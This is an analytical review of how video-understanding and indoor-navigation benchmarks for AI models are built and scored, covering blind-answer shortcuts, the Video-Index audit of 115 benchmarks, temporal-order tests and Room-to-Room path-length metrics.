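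This is better evidence of transfer than Paxion's, but a language model wrote all the wrong captions, so training on either kind may teach a model to notice rewritten text. The trained model also had extra training on cooking videos. In a third test, Yang and colleagues used only real captions and grouped together videos with the same main object. Their model ranked the right match first 34.5% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the best of the other models they tested.

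### Four answers that must all be right

A test can rule out the text shortcut by pairing the questions as well as the videos. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBlind*, did this for 600 items, each with two videos and two questions. In one example, a girl walks through a park and gradually speeds up, and in the other video she gradually slows down. The right answers are:

| Video | "Does the girl gradually speed up?" | "Does the girl gradually slow down?" |
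|---|---|---|
| She speeds up | Yes | No |
| She slows down | No | Yes |

The model gets one video and one question at a time, so it answers four times. It gets credit for the item only if all four answers are right. For a model that guesses each time, the chance of this is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} = 6.25\%.$$

Other models that can't detect the motion would get different item scores. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question, whatever the video, would get half the answers right but no complete items. A model that picks an interpretation of each video at random, then answers both questions consistently with it, would get each video right half the time and both right 25% of the time. All of these models would get 50% of single answers right. So a low item score, such as 15%, can't show by itself whether a model detects the motion at all, and we should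 read it together with the accuracy on single answers.

| Model | Single answers | Complete items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 43.5% |
| Molmo2-8B (best open model) | 68.7% | 31.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 13.6% |
| People | 99.3% | 98.2% |

Li and colleagues think the large gap between the two columns suggests that shortcuts often drive the single answers. I don't think the gap shows this, because we should expect one that size anyway. If GPT-5's four answers were independent, it would get all of them right in $0.773^4 \approx 36\%$ of cases, which is less than it actually did. Alternatively, suppose that it knows the answers for a share $k$ of the items and is right half the time on the rest. Then

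$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k) = 0.773, \qquad k \approx 0.55.$$

The measured 46.3% lies between these two figures. Scoring complete items mainly removes credit for lucky guesses. The comparison with people is more important. They got about twice as many items right as the best model.

Li and colleagues also ran three checks for shortcuts with GPT-5:

| What GPT-5 received | Single answers | Complete items |
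|---|---|---|
| The question and the video | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| The question and one random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| The question only | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| The question and the frames in random order | 49.6% | 3.0% |

In all three checks, GPT-5 was close to 50% on single answers. Its item scores fell below 6.25%, as we would expect if it tends to repeat its answer when a question is repeated. Many other video benchmarks fail checks like these. The results also reflect well on GPT-5, because it can't have reached 46.3% by recognising objects or guessing from the wording. It must have used the order of the frames.

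Part of the remaining gap comes from how the models receive video. The main test gave them one frame per second from clips that average 8.5 seconds. Someone shaking a cup may look much like someone holding it still in eight or nine frames. At five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro rose to 56.2% and GPT-5 to 51.0%, but both scores fell at ten. More reasoning also raised GPT-5 from 46.7% to 50.0% on a random 30% of the items, but neither change brought a model close to human performance.

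The two leading models have almost the same total score but different weaknesses. On closely related actions, such as opening and closing a door, GPT-5 got 62.5% of the items right and Gemini 3 Pro got 50.0%. On speed, GPT-5 got 21.4% and Gemini 57.1%. On the direction of movement, GPT-5 got 40.0% and Gemini 24.3%. Some of these categories are small (the percentages for speed imply about 28 items), so the exact figures are uncertain, but the total score clearly leaves out a lot about what each model can recognise.

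### Why a reversed video can look normal to a model

While TimeBlind tests understanding of what happens in a video, *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the video's direction can be recognised as forwards or reversed. Its clips come from an earlier experiment with human viewers, who were strongly biased towards judging clips as normal. They mistook 39% of the reversed clips for normal ones, but only 9% of the normal clips for reversed ones. Matta and colleagues kept 212 clips that people find clear, including falls, explosions and someone dividing something by hand. People judged the direction correctly 89.2% of the time.

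Open models scored about 50%, and one, Qwen2-VL-7B, labeled every clip as forward. The best model in the study, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 29 points below people. Matta and colleagues also trained two open models on up to 5,000 forward and reversed examples from the same source, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Training on reversed clips therefore does not reliably help, even with footage from the same source, although Paxion's large gains on SSv2 show that it can.

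A model may also report an expected event instead of the one in the video. *ArrowGEV* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find when an event happened, such as someone opening a door. When the video ran backwards, so that the door closed, the model often still marked the corresponding moment. This evidence is weakened by the request, which implies that the event is there, so the moment when the door moves could be a reasonable answer.

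*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) separates this kind of expectation from the effects of the order in which the frames arrive and of the position code, a signal attached to each frame that marks its place in the sequence. When the experimenters played a video backwards but changed the codes to match the original order, Molmo2 reported the forward events almost as accurately as usual. Molmo2 does worse when the frames are shuffled, so it does use order, but it takes that order from the codes.

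### Training data that can't be learned without order

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both have successors, so the TimeBlind scores show how models performed in early 2026. More recent results suggest that the problem persists in open models. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested three of them on TOMATO benchmark questions about speed and frequency. They scored 15.7%, 30.5% and 32.4%, while guessing would score 24.4%. In one clip, a toy car speeds up, covering more distance in each interval, but all three models answered that its speed was constant.

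Luan and colleagues think that one cause is training data that a model can learn without using the order of the frames. Suppose that the clips of objects speeding up also tend to be shorter, or to end in a different place. A model can then learn the length or the end position, much as the network in the star-and-moon example learned location. To prevent this, they require that the frames, taken without their order, be equally likely under both answers. If $M(V)$ stands for the unordered frames of a video $V$, $q$ for the question, and $c$ and $c'$ for two possible answers, the condition is

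$$P(M(V) \mid q, c) = P(M(V) \mid q, c').$$

Pairing a clip with its reverse is a simple way to test whether a model uses the order of frames. Both clips contain exactly the same frames, but "speeding up" in one becomes "slowing down" in the other. If every clip has such a partner, a model that ignores order can't do better than always giving the more common of the two answers.

The researchers generated 4,000 such artificial clips and trained the three models on them. Average accuracy on four existing benchmarks rose by 7.6, 4.9 and 5.1 points. The largest gains, 14 to 22 points, were on TOMATO. When they repeated the training with the frames shuffled, the average changed by less than one point. The improvement therefore depended on frame order, not merely on extra practice with the question format.

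These models improved on videos quite unlike their artificial training clips, whereas Paxion's module lost accuracy on unfamiliar footage. One likely reason is that Luan and colleagues also trained them to give the same answers as before on 2,140 real videos, which protects their existing abilities. The transfer is less surprising because the researchers chose the kinds of motion with the four benchmarks in mind. The models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, so their low starting scores are weak evidence about the best closed models of late 2026.

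## An audit of 115 video benchmarks and what can be answered without watching

Testers can check almost any multiple-choice video benchmark by hiding the video or shuffling its frames, as Li and colleagues did with TimeBlind. In *Video-Index* (October 2026), Song, Xu and colleagues ran such checks on 115 benchmarks. They started from 605 video benchmarks released over five years and kept 115 that had public data and multiple-choice questions in English and did not need sound. They sampled about 300 questions from most of these. The subjects range from kitchens to traffic accidents and colonoscopies, and many questions concern actions, such as what a person will do next.

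### Five levels of attack

In the audit, an attack is any method of answering from incomplete information. The audit has five levels, and attackers get more information at each one.

| Level | What the attacker receives | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options without the question | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5; a rule that always picks the most common answer position |
| Text | The question and the options | Claude Opus 5; Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash |
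| Other items | Other test questions with their answers | A rule that copies the answer to a nearly identical question; a language model that sees eight similar questions; a statistical model that predicts the answer letter from the wording |
| Frame | One frame, or a short caption for each of 32 frames | Gemini 3.5 Flash (frame); Claude Opus 5 (captions) |
| Order | 32 frames in random order, or frames from only a tenth of the video | Gemini 3.5 Flash; Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model |

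One question in the benchmark ExAct is which expert comment fits a basketball shot. The correct option is the only one that uses "participant" instead of "player" and the only one that gives no reason for its advice. Claude Opus 5 picked it without seeing the question or the video. The model was right on 240 of the 300 ExAct questions in the sample, compared with about 60 expected from guessing.

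In TimeScope, a question about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee appears twice, once with a three-minute video and once with an hour-long one. The options and the answer are the same both times, so an attacker that has seen one item can copy its answer to the other.

NExT-QA has a question about why a blade stopped moving. The captions describe a man and a small drone in a garden, but the attacker never sees the blade stop. Three of the four wrong options name a baby, a lady or a girl as the cause, and none of them appears in any caption, so "the man stopped it" is the natural choice.

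### When a benchmark breaks

Song and colleagues define the *exploitability* of a benchmark as the accuracy of the best attacker minus chance:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_\ell} \text{acc}(a) - c.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_\ell$ is the set of all attackers up to level $\ell$, $\text{acc}(a)$ is the accuracy of attacker $a$, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. Each level includes the attackers from the levels before it, so exploitability never falls from one level to the next.

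They then compare exploitability with the score of a reference model that receives the video. This is usually Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames in the right order. If its accuracy is $s^*$, the benchmark *breaks* at the first level where, in percentage points,

$$\varepsilon_\ell \ge s^* - c - 5.$$

The 5 points are a tolerance, about as large as the sampling error of a score based on 300 questions.

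Suppose chance is 25%, the best blind reader scores 60% and the reference model scores 64%. Exploitability at the text level is $60 - 25 = 35$ points, and the threshold is $64 - 25 - 5 = 34$. The benchmark breaks at the text level, unless an attacker that saw only the options had already reached the threshold. Watching the video added only 4 points to the blind reader's score.

Chance appears on both sides of the rule and cancels out, so a benchmark breaks when the best attacker scores within 5 points of the reference model. A benchmark can survive this test and still have shortcuts. If the reference model in the example had scored 66%, the benchmark would have survived even though a blind reader could answer 60% of the questions.

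A benchmark can also break even if none of its questions can be answered without watching. On LongTimeScope, a test with very long videos, chance is 17% and the reference model scored 19% even with 128 frames. The threshold is $19 - 17 - 5 = -3$ points, so random guessing is enough to break the benchmark. This kind of break means the questions were too hard for the reference model, at least with that many frames.

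### How many broke, and where

An attacker could break 35 of the 115 benchmarks without any video frames, while 38 withstood all five levels of attack. The most extreme case is VAU-Bench, which is about unusual events in videos. Its scores were 96% without frames and 94% with 32 frames.

| First level at which the benchmark breaks | All attacks | Only attacks that bear on the benchmark's claim |
|---|---|---|
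| Options | 17 | 17 |
| Text | 13 | 6 |
| Other items | 5 | 6 |
| Frame | 27 | 33 |
| Order | 15 | 0 |
| None | 38 | 53 |

The last column gives a fairer recount. A benchmark about which objects are in a kitchen doesn't need questions that depend on frame order, and a benchmark of expert knowledge is meant to measure a model's existing knowledge. Song and colleagues therefore counted the order attacks only for the 18 benchmarks about time, and left out the blind readers for the 32 benchmarks about reasoning and knowledge. With these changes, 29 benchmarks fail before any frame is shown, and 53 withstand all the attacks that apply to them.

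The exact numbers also depend on the tolerance. In the main count, 45 benchmarks survive at a tolerance of 3 points and 19 at 8 points. The number that fail before any frame is shown varies less, from 33 to 49. With Claude Opus 5 as the reference model, that number is 31.

Most breaks at the frame level seem to come from captions rather than single frames. Of the 78 benchmarks with all the relevant tests, a model given one frame came within 5 points of the reference model on 8, and a model given captions did so on 23. Captions for 32 frames, given in order, describe much of what happens in a video. A reader who learns that a woman is holding a whole potato, then a knife, and then a bowl of slices has learned about the action from visual information, although another model looked at the frames. Some of these benchmarks may therefore test knowledge of actions quite well, but they don't test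 whether a model can perceive movement.

Shuffling the frames had little effect on most benchmarks. Across 51 benchmarks, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy with the frames in random order, and 78% with only a tenth of the video. These percentages include answers a model would get right by guessing. A model that scores 60% on four-choice questions is 35 points above chance. If it keeps 96% of its accuracy, it falls to 57.6% and keeps 93% of those points. If it keeps 78%, it falls to 46.8% and keeps only 62% of them. So shortening the video reduces performance more than the raw figure suggests, but the effect of shuffling remains small.

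Benchmarks designed to depend on time did better, with 10 of 18 surviving every level, compared with 13 of 45 for perception, 7 of 20 for spatial and physical questions, and 8 of 32 for reasoning and knowledge. On TVBench, shuffling cut the reference model's accuracy from 63% to about 30%, roughly chance. TimeBlind also survived. The best attacker that used other test items scored 21 points below chance on it, presumably because its paired questions have opposite answers, so copying an answer from one to the other makes it wrong. Designers can evidently close these shortcuts when they try, but 6 of 15 benchmarks described in their papers as tests of reasoning about time kept more than 90% of their accuracy after shuffling.

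The audit also found a lot of repetition. In 63 of the benchmarks, at least half of the questions were near-duplicates of others. By a standard measure of diversity, a sample of 200 questions typically had as much variety as 32 distinct ones. In VF-Eval, the answer to all 1,826 yes-or-no questions is "yes".

### Are newer benchmarks worse?

The share of benchmarks that break before any frame is shown rises from 19% for those released through 2024 to 34% for those released in 2025 and 2026. Almost all of the increase comes from the text and other-items levels, where newer benchmarks account for 17 of the 18 breaks.

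Song and colleagues suggest that language models are part of the cause, because many recent benchmarks use them to write or polish questions and answers. A language model tends to write correct answers that sound plausible and wrong answers that another language model would rate as unlikely. It may also leave patterns in the options, like the odd wording in the ExAct question.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the rise itself is not strong. Only 26 of the benchmarks are from 2024 or earlier, so 19% means five benchmarks, and two or three more would remove much of the difference. The rise persists with other tolerances and another reference model, but those recounts use the same 115 benchmarks and can't rule out luck. The median advantage of blind reading over chance, another measure in the audit, shows no steady trend. It was 14 points for benchmarks from 2023, 8 for 2024,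 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026. Comparing human-written and model-written questions from the same year would test the explanation more directly.

### What the models get wrong

The audit also covered the reference errors on benchmarks that remained after the first three levels. Claude Opus 5 received the frames, the question, the right answer and the wrong answer with its reasoning, and assigned each error to an ability. An error counted only if two independent judgments agreed. On 27 of the 76 benchmarks with enough errors to analyse, the most common category was fine-grained action, such as telling apart two similar movements. Spatial relations were the most common on 13, and event order and action counting on 7 each.

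These counts evidently leave out the most common label, "language prior", which marks errors where the model relied on what usually happens instead of what the frames show. In a fuller breakdown for 67 benchmarks, this label accounts for 49% of the errors and fine-grained action for 9%. The two are hard to separate because a model that can't make out a movement still has to choose an option and may pick the most familiar one. The language-prior errors could therefore include many failures to see the action. A judge that works from still frames and written reasoning may not be able to tell whether the model guessed because it missed the movement or relied on the prior from the start.

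### Knowing about actions without seeing them

In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how well seven models answer questions from three popular video benchmarks using the text alone. VideoMME covers general topics, while VideoMMMU and MMVU contain expert-level questions. The table shows results for two of the models.

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5, no video | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no video | Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected for guessing |
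|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% | 44% |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8% | 41.0% | 61.1% | 57% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 57.1% | 63.4% | 54% |

They conclude that models can answer 40% to 60% of the questions from text alone. This overstates the share somewhat, because it includes lucky guesses. The same correction as for GPT-5's TimeBlind score gives the share $k$ that a model really knows:

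$$k = \frac{\text{acc} - c}{1 - c}.$$

The last column gives this estimate. For GPT-5 the shares are lower, at 31%, 35% and 47%.

Without the video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3 to 8 points higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks. VideoMME excluded questions that the leading model of the time could answer blind, but later models can answer many of the remaining questions blind. A newer model can therefore score higher overall without getting more from the video. Zhang and colleagues found that the gain from adding the video often stayed flat or shrank in newer or larger models. Some of this may be unavoidable, since a model that already answers 60% of the questions blind has less room to gain from the video.

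The audit's examples show how models can answer questions without watching the video. A model asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it can choose "It becomes more colorful" from the meaning of "decorate". It can choose a rope as the thing a person relies on while descending a cliff. If the question is where someone is pouring cooking oil, it can rule out the sink, the floor and the counter, which leaves the wok. Asked what a cat is doing, it may guess that the cat is grooming itself and be right.

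The rope and wok answers draw on knowledge about actions, so a high blind score doesn't mean that a model lacks such knowledge. But the correct answers to these questions describe what usually happens, so the questions don't test whether the model would notice if the cook poured the oil into the sink.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such questions do harm in training. From a set of 263,071 training questions about videos and images, they removed every question that GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered correctly from the text alone, which left 181,710 (69.1%). They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. The model scored up to 6.2 points higher when trained on the smaller set than on the full one.

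That figure is the best case. With 16 frames per video, the average over the three benchmarks rose from 54.6% for the original model to 56.8%, a gain of 2.2 points. On the questions that need the video, the gain was 2.3 points. If the training had mainly taught the model to use the video better, the gain should have been clearly larger on those questions. The method does compare favourably with others. Two other training methods improved the average by 1.3 and 1.6 points, but gained only 0.6 and 1.2 points on the questions that need the video.

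The filter also removes easy questions, and harder training questions might help for reasons unrelated to vision. Training on an equally hard set that still includes questions answerable from text would test whether difficulty alone explains the improvement.

### Training a blind model on the test itself

A blind test shows what a model can answer from the knowledge it already has, but not what it could learn from patterns in a particular benchmark. To measure that, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers train a model on their own test questions before releasing them, a practice that is normally forbidden. Their study is not fully independent of the audit, since Shusheng Yang worked on both and one of the audit's attackers follows this method.

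The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the pictures or videos and keep the questions, options and answers.
2. Divide the questions at random into five equal parts.
3. Train a language model on four parts and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every part has served as the test.
4. Compare the result with the score of the same model before training.

Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a small text model. The model never trains on the question it has to answer, so any improvement must come from patterns the questions share.

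| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (pictures) | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 |
| MMStar (picture questions chosen to need the picture) | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 |
| MMMU (college-level picture questions) | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

Training raised scores most on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench. Both build their questions from templates, and the patterns in the answers are easy to find. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, the untrained model scored 25.5%, close to its 24.2% on MMStar. The two would have looked equally safe in an ordinary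 blind test, but training added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

MMMU has the opposite problem. Training on its questions taught the model almost nothing, but the much stronger GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures. It probably used general knowledge, and rebalancing the answers would not prevent that.

A model in normal use never sees the test answers, but it may train on questions from the same generator. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, about other rooms. Its score rose 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7% to 57.1%) and 18.8 points without it (from 25.9% to 44.7%). Without the blind comparison, the gain with video would look like a large improvement in understanding rooms. Action benchmarks whose training and test questions come from one generator, such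 as CLEVR_HYP, carry the same risk.

To reduce the problem, the researchers used hand-written rules to remove the most predictable questions, 54% of VSI-Bench. On the remaining questions, the trained model scored 48.7% with the video and 32.0% without it. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged. But the filtered test is less balanced, because the rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

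VSI-Bench is nevertheless one of the 38 benchmarks that passed Song and colleagues' audit. It passed because no attacker came close to the reference model, which scored about 60% on it. The two results are compatible, since a model can still raise its score considerably by learning the patterns of a benchmark that passes.

### The 840 questions that defeated every attack

Song and colleagues used the audit to build a new test, also called Video-Index. From a pool of more than 500,000 questions, they selected 840 on which the attackers had done especially badly, with 210 each for perception, time, space and reasoning. Chance accuracy on the test is 29.7%.

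| System | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3% | 18.7% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed set of frames | 56.8% | 21.3% |
| Human volunteers | 55.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 54.7% | 23.9% |
| Molmo2-8B (best open model) | 19.0% | 4.8% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3% with the video, 60.6 points higher than without it, so it can't have reached that score by reading the options alone. A leading model can evidently get most answers from the video when the text doesn't help.

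All nine open models scored below chance even with the video, mainly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They removed every question that either of two small open models had answered correctly under any of the attacks. One of the two received 32 frames in the right order, so some of its correct answers may not have relied on a shortcut. Suppose a small model guesses on every four-choice question. It gets about a quarter of them right by luck, and if the researchers remove those, it scores zero on the rest. Other small models that favour the same wrong options will also score below chance. The 19.0% therefore exaggerates how far open models lag on ordinary video questions.

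Selecting the hardest questions also picks up questions whose official answers are wrong. Claude Opus 5 checked an initial set of 840 against the video frames and found that the frames contradicted 205 of the official answers. Song and colleagues replaced these questions and 167 others. In the final set, Claude confirmed the answers to 533 questions. Another 88 use reversed clips, for which the right answer follows from the reversal. The remaining 219, about a quarter of the "verified" set, come from videos of a minute or more. The frames neither confirmed nor ruled out their answers, so some of these may still be wrong. The check may also favour Claude models, since it removed questions whose official answers Claude judged wrong, although GPT-6 Astra still came first.

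Some models had tools to search the video, extract frames, crop them and zoom in, while the open models received a fixed set of at most 512 small frames. Tools raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy by 19.8 points on questions it attempted both with and without them. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Molmo2-8B therefore reflects differences in both the models and how they could examine the video. Claude Opus 5 with fixed frames is a better comparison with Molmo2-8B, and it still scored about 38 points higher.

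One question uses a clip of a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis, played backwards, the same kind of reversal that models failed on in ActionBench in 2023. All nine open models, and Claude Opus 5 with fixed frames, answered that the insect turns into a butterfly. With tools, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that the butterfly turns back into its earlier form. Claude Opus 5 therefore probably erred with fixed frames because it didn't look closely enough, rather than because it couldn't recognise a reversed action.

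The human score of 55.0% is harder to interpret. The volunteers scored 56%, 68%, 56% and 40% on the four groups of questions. These are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 questions per group, or 100 in all. If that is right, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. GPT-6 Astra would still be clearly ahead of the volunteers, but Claude Opus 5 with fixed frames and Gemini 3.1 Pro would not be clearly different from them.

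The volunteers' score also depends on how they could watch the videos. One question asks how many price tags a shopper touches after closing a drawer, in a video of about five minutes. A person who sees it once at normal speed could easily lose count, while a person who can pause, replay and take notes should do much better. GPT-6 Astra could go back to any stored frame, but it still answered one instead of four. People made almost no mistakes on the short clips of TimeBlind, so their 55.0% on Video-Index probably has more to do with long videos, careful counting and doubtful answer keys than with any limit on how well people understand actions.

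## Following directions in buildings the model has not seen

In *vision-and-language navigation*, an agent must follow written directions through a building using what it sees. Each move changes its next view, so one wrong turn can spoil the rest of the route, whereas a wrong answer to a question about a video does not affect the next question. The agent also has no answer options to compare. Even so, some high scores on navigation benchmarks have overstated what agents can do.

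### The Room-to-Room benchmark

The most widely used test is Room-to-Room (R2R), which *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced. It uses photographic scans of 90 real buildings, including homes, offices, churches and hotels. Crowd workers wrote 21,567 sets of directions, averaging 29 words each. A typical set directs the agent left down the hallway towards the exit sign, through the door on the left and up to a table.

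The original version represents each building as a graph of linked points. At each point, the agent sees a 360-degree photograph and either jumps to a neighbouring point or stops. It succeeds only if it stops within 3 metres of the goal.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (2020) gives the exact split:

| Part | Buildings | Sets of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 61 | 14,025 |
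| Seen validation | The same 61 | 1,020 |
| Unseen validation | 11 new ones | 2,349 |
| Test | 18 new ones | 4,173 |

The seen validation set has new directions for the training buildings, so comparing an agent's scores on the seen and unseen sets shows how much the agent depends on having trained in a building.

### A success rate of 78% and a path of 687 metres

In their 2022 survey, Sampat and colleagues listed a success rate on R2R of 78% for the best model and 86% for people. The model's paths averaged 686.54 metres, however, compared with 11.85 metres for people.

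These figures match a type of leaderboard entry that Guhur, Tapaswi and colleagues (2021), in *Airbert*, describe. Their system scored 77% with a path of 687 metres, and 78% when they added an earlier model, VLN-BERT. It did not follow the directions one step at a time. Instead:

1. An older navigation agent proposed 30 routes from the starting point. It used beam search, which keeps many promising partial routes instead of committing to one.
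2. A group of models scored how well the photographs along each route matched the directions.
3. The system chose the route with the best score, and the end of that route counted as its stopping place.

*Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* (Majumdar, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduced VLN-BERT, which chooses a route from a set of up to 30 candidates. This turns navigation into a multiple-choice question, and the paper found that more than 99% of the sets contained a route to the goal.

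The leaderboard's path length includes the distance covered during exploration. For 30 routes, 687 metres is about 23 metres each, roughly the distance an agent would cover walking a ten-metre route and back.

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) had already proposed a measure that penalises this, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \text{mean}\left(s \times \frac{d}{\max(d,\, w)}\right).$$

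The mean is over all attempts. For each attempt, $s$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, $d$ is the length of the shortest route, and $w$ is the distance the agent walked. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. As *SmallPlan* (2025) points out, an agent that succeeds half the time, by the shortest route, gets the same score, so readers need the success rate as well as SPL to tell the two apart.

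Suppose the shortest routes average 10 metres. The survey's two entries then come to roughly

$$0.78 \times \frac{10}{686.54} \approx 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.86 \times \frac{10}{11.85} \approx 0.73.$$

These are estimates from averages, but the leaderboard also gives 0.01 for the 77% system.

| System | Success | Path | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREVALENT, an agent that walks a single route | 59% | 10.2 m | 0.56 |
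| Airbert system, with its exploration | 77% | 687 m | 0.01 |
| Airbert system, chosen route only (unseen validation) | 75% | 10.0 m | 0.70 |

An SPL of 0.01 is arguably too harsh. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a household robot would work in the same home for a long time. It could explore once and remember what it saw, so only the route it then chose should count. That is a sensible task, but it differs from finding the way through an unfamiliar building on the first attempt, which the people evidently did, given their short paths. PREVALENT's 59% is a fairer match for the people's 86%, and it puts the gap at 27 points instead of 8.

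### Why agents did worse in new buildings

Agents that walked a single route usually did much better in the buildings they had trained in. Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, compared ten earlier agents. Nine of them scored 9.7 to 30.9 points lower in unseen buildings, and the tenth scored only 31% in both. The researchers looked for the cause of this "environment bias" by testing a standard agent that scored 56.1% in seen buildings and 47.5% in unseen ones.

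They first checked whether directions for new buildings used unfamiliar phrases, by measuring how closely the directions for seen and unseen buildings resembled the training ones. The two sets were about equally similar to the training data. Among directions with the same similarity, the agent still did better in seen buildings, so the wording could not explain the gap.

Next they trained the agent with every photograph replaced by zeros, leaving only the directions and the graph. It scored 38.5% in seen buildings and 41.0% in unseen ones, so the graph was not the main cause either. Photographs added 17.6 percentage points in the training buildings but only 6.5 in new ones, so most of the gain did not carry over. An agent without photographs can score this well partly because R2R routes cover only about six points on the graph, and the links at each point limit where it can go.

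That left the visual surroundings. Zhang and colleagues divided the training buildings in two, once by area and once by floor, and trained the agent on one side only. The table shows its success rates:

| Division | Routes that meet training routes | Other part of the same buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By area | 58.9% | 52.6% | 46.7% |
| By floor | 62.5% | 47.8% | 42.4% |

With the division by floor, success fell 14.7 points when the agent moved to another floor of a familiar building, and was only 5.4 points lower still in a new building. With the division by area, success also fell with distance from the training routes, from 56.3% on the nearest routes to 43.6% on the farthest. The agent seems to have learned particular places rather than whole buildings.

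Finally, they changed the agent's visual input. The standard agent gets 2,048 numbers per view from an image network, and these numbers carry details such as texture and colour. The replacement inputs describe what is in the view and leave out most of those details.

| Description of each view | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 image features | 56.1% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities for 1,000 object labels | 47.1% | 48.2% |
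| Areas covered by detected objects | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| Areas covered by 42 categories, estimated by a small network | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| The same areas, taken from the dataset's own labels | 55.6% | 56.2% |

With the estimated areas, the gap shrank from 8.6 points to 0.7. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to low-level appearance. Houses and rooms have their own styles, so two sofas may produce very different image features even though they share a label. An agent that has learned the look of one sofa may not recognise the other as the same kind of landmark.

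The fourth row is the best evidence for this. The small network estimates the areas from the same 2,048 features, so it adds no information about the view, but the agent still gained 5.8 points in new buildings. The features must already have contained useful information, and the agent relied on other details instead. However, the small network needed labelled scenes for its own training.

The other results are more mixed. The object labels closed the gap mostly by making the agent worse in seen buildings. The same happened with the estimated areas on R4R, a version with longer routes, where the gap fell from 23.9 points to 3.7 because the score in seen buildings dropped by 16.6 points and the unseen score rose by 3.6. For two other R2R agents, the new description reduced the gap from 25.9 to 14.4 points and from 21.1 to 7.9. Appearance was probably a large part of the problem, but not all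 of it. A description with 42 numbers also gives an agent less to memorise, whether appearance or layout.

If appearance matters this much, training on more varied interiors should help. Guhur and colleagues trained Airbert on 1.4 million photographs from home-rental listings before training it on R2R. When Airbert and VLN-BERT learned from the R2R directions for a single building, Airbert chose a correct route in unseen buildings 50.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% for VLN-BERT.

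The size of the gap also depends on how a benchmark divides its data. Touchdown, a test of following directions through city streets, did not originally separate seen from unseen areas. Zhang and colleagues' agent scored 15.0% and 14.2% on Touchdown's two evaluation sets. When they divided the city by latitude, the agent scored 17.5% in the part used for training and 5.3% in the other part.

### Which words the agents relied on

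A blind score of 41% suggests that agents can do fairly well by relying on phrases such as "turn right". In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested this by hiding words from nine trained agents. They hid words for objects, such as "hallway" and "table", in one version and what they count as direction words, such as "left" and "stop", in another. As a control, they hid the same number of other words at random. The table gives the relative change in success for four of the agents. RxR is an indoor benchmark with longer directions than R2R.

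| Agent and benchmark | Normal success | Objects hidden | Control | Directions hidden | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, R2R | 49.8% | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
| PREVALENT, R2R | 57.1% | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| HAMT, RxR | 52.5% | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |
| ARC, Touchdown | 15.2% | −36% | −55% | −90% | −23% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that indoor agents use both object words and direction words, while outdoor agents depend heavily on direction words and understand objects poorly. The indoor results depend on how many words the researchers hid. An R2R instruction has about six object words and two direction words. When the effect was measured per word and against the controls, direction words mattered more than object words to all four R2R agents in the study.

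Outdoors, hiding random words as a control hurt performance more than hiding the words for objects, probably because the random words could include direction words. In the example that Zhu and colleagues print, they include both "left" and "stop".

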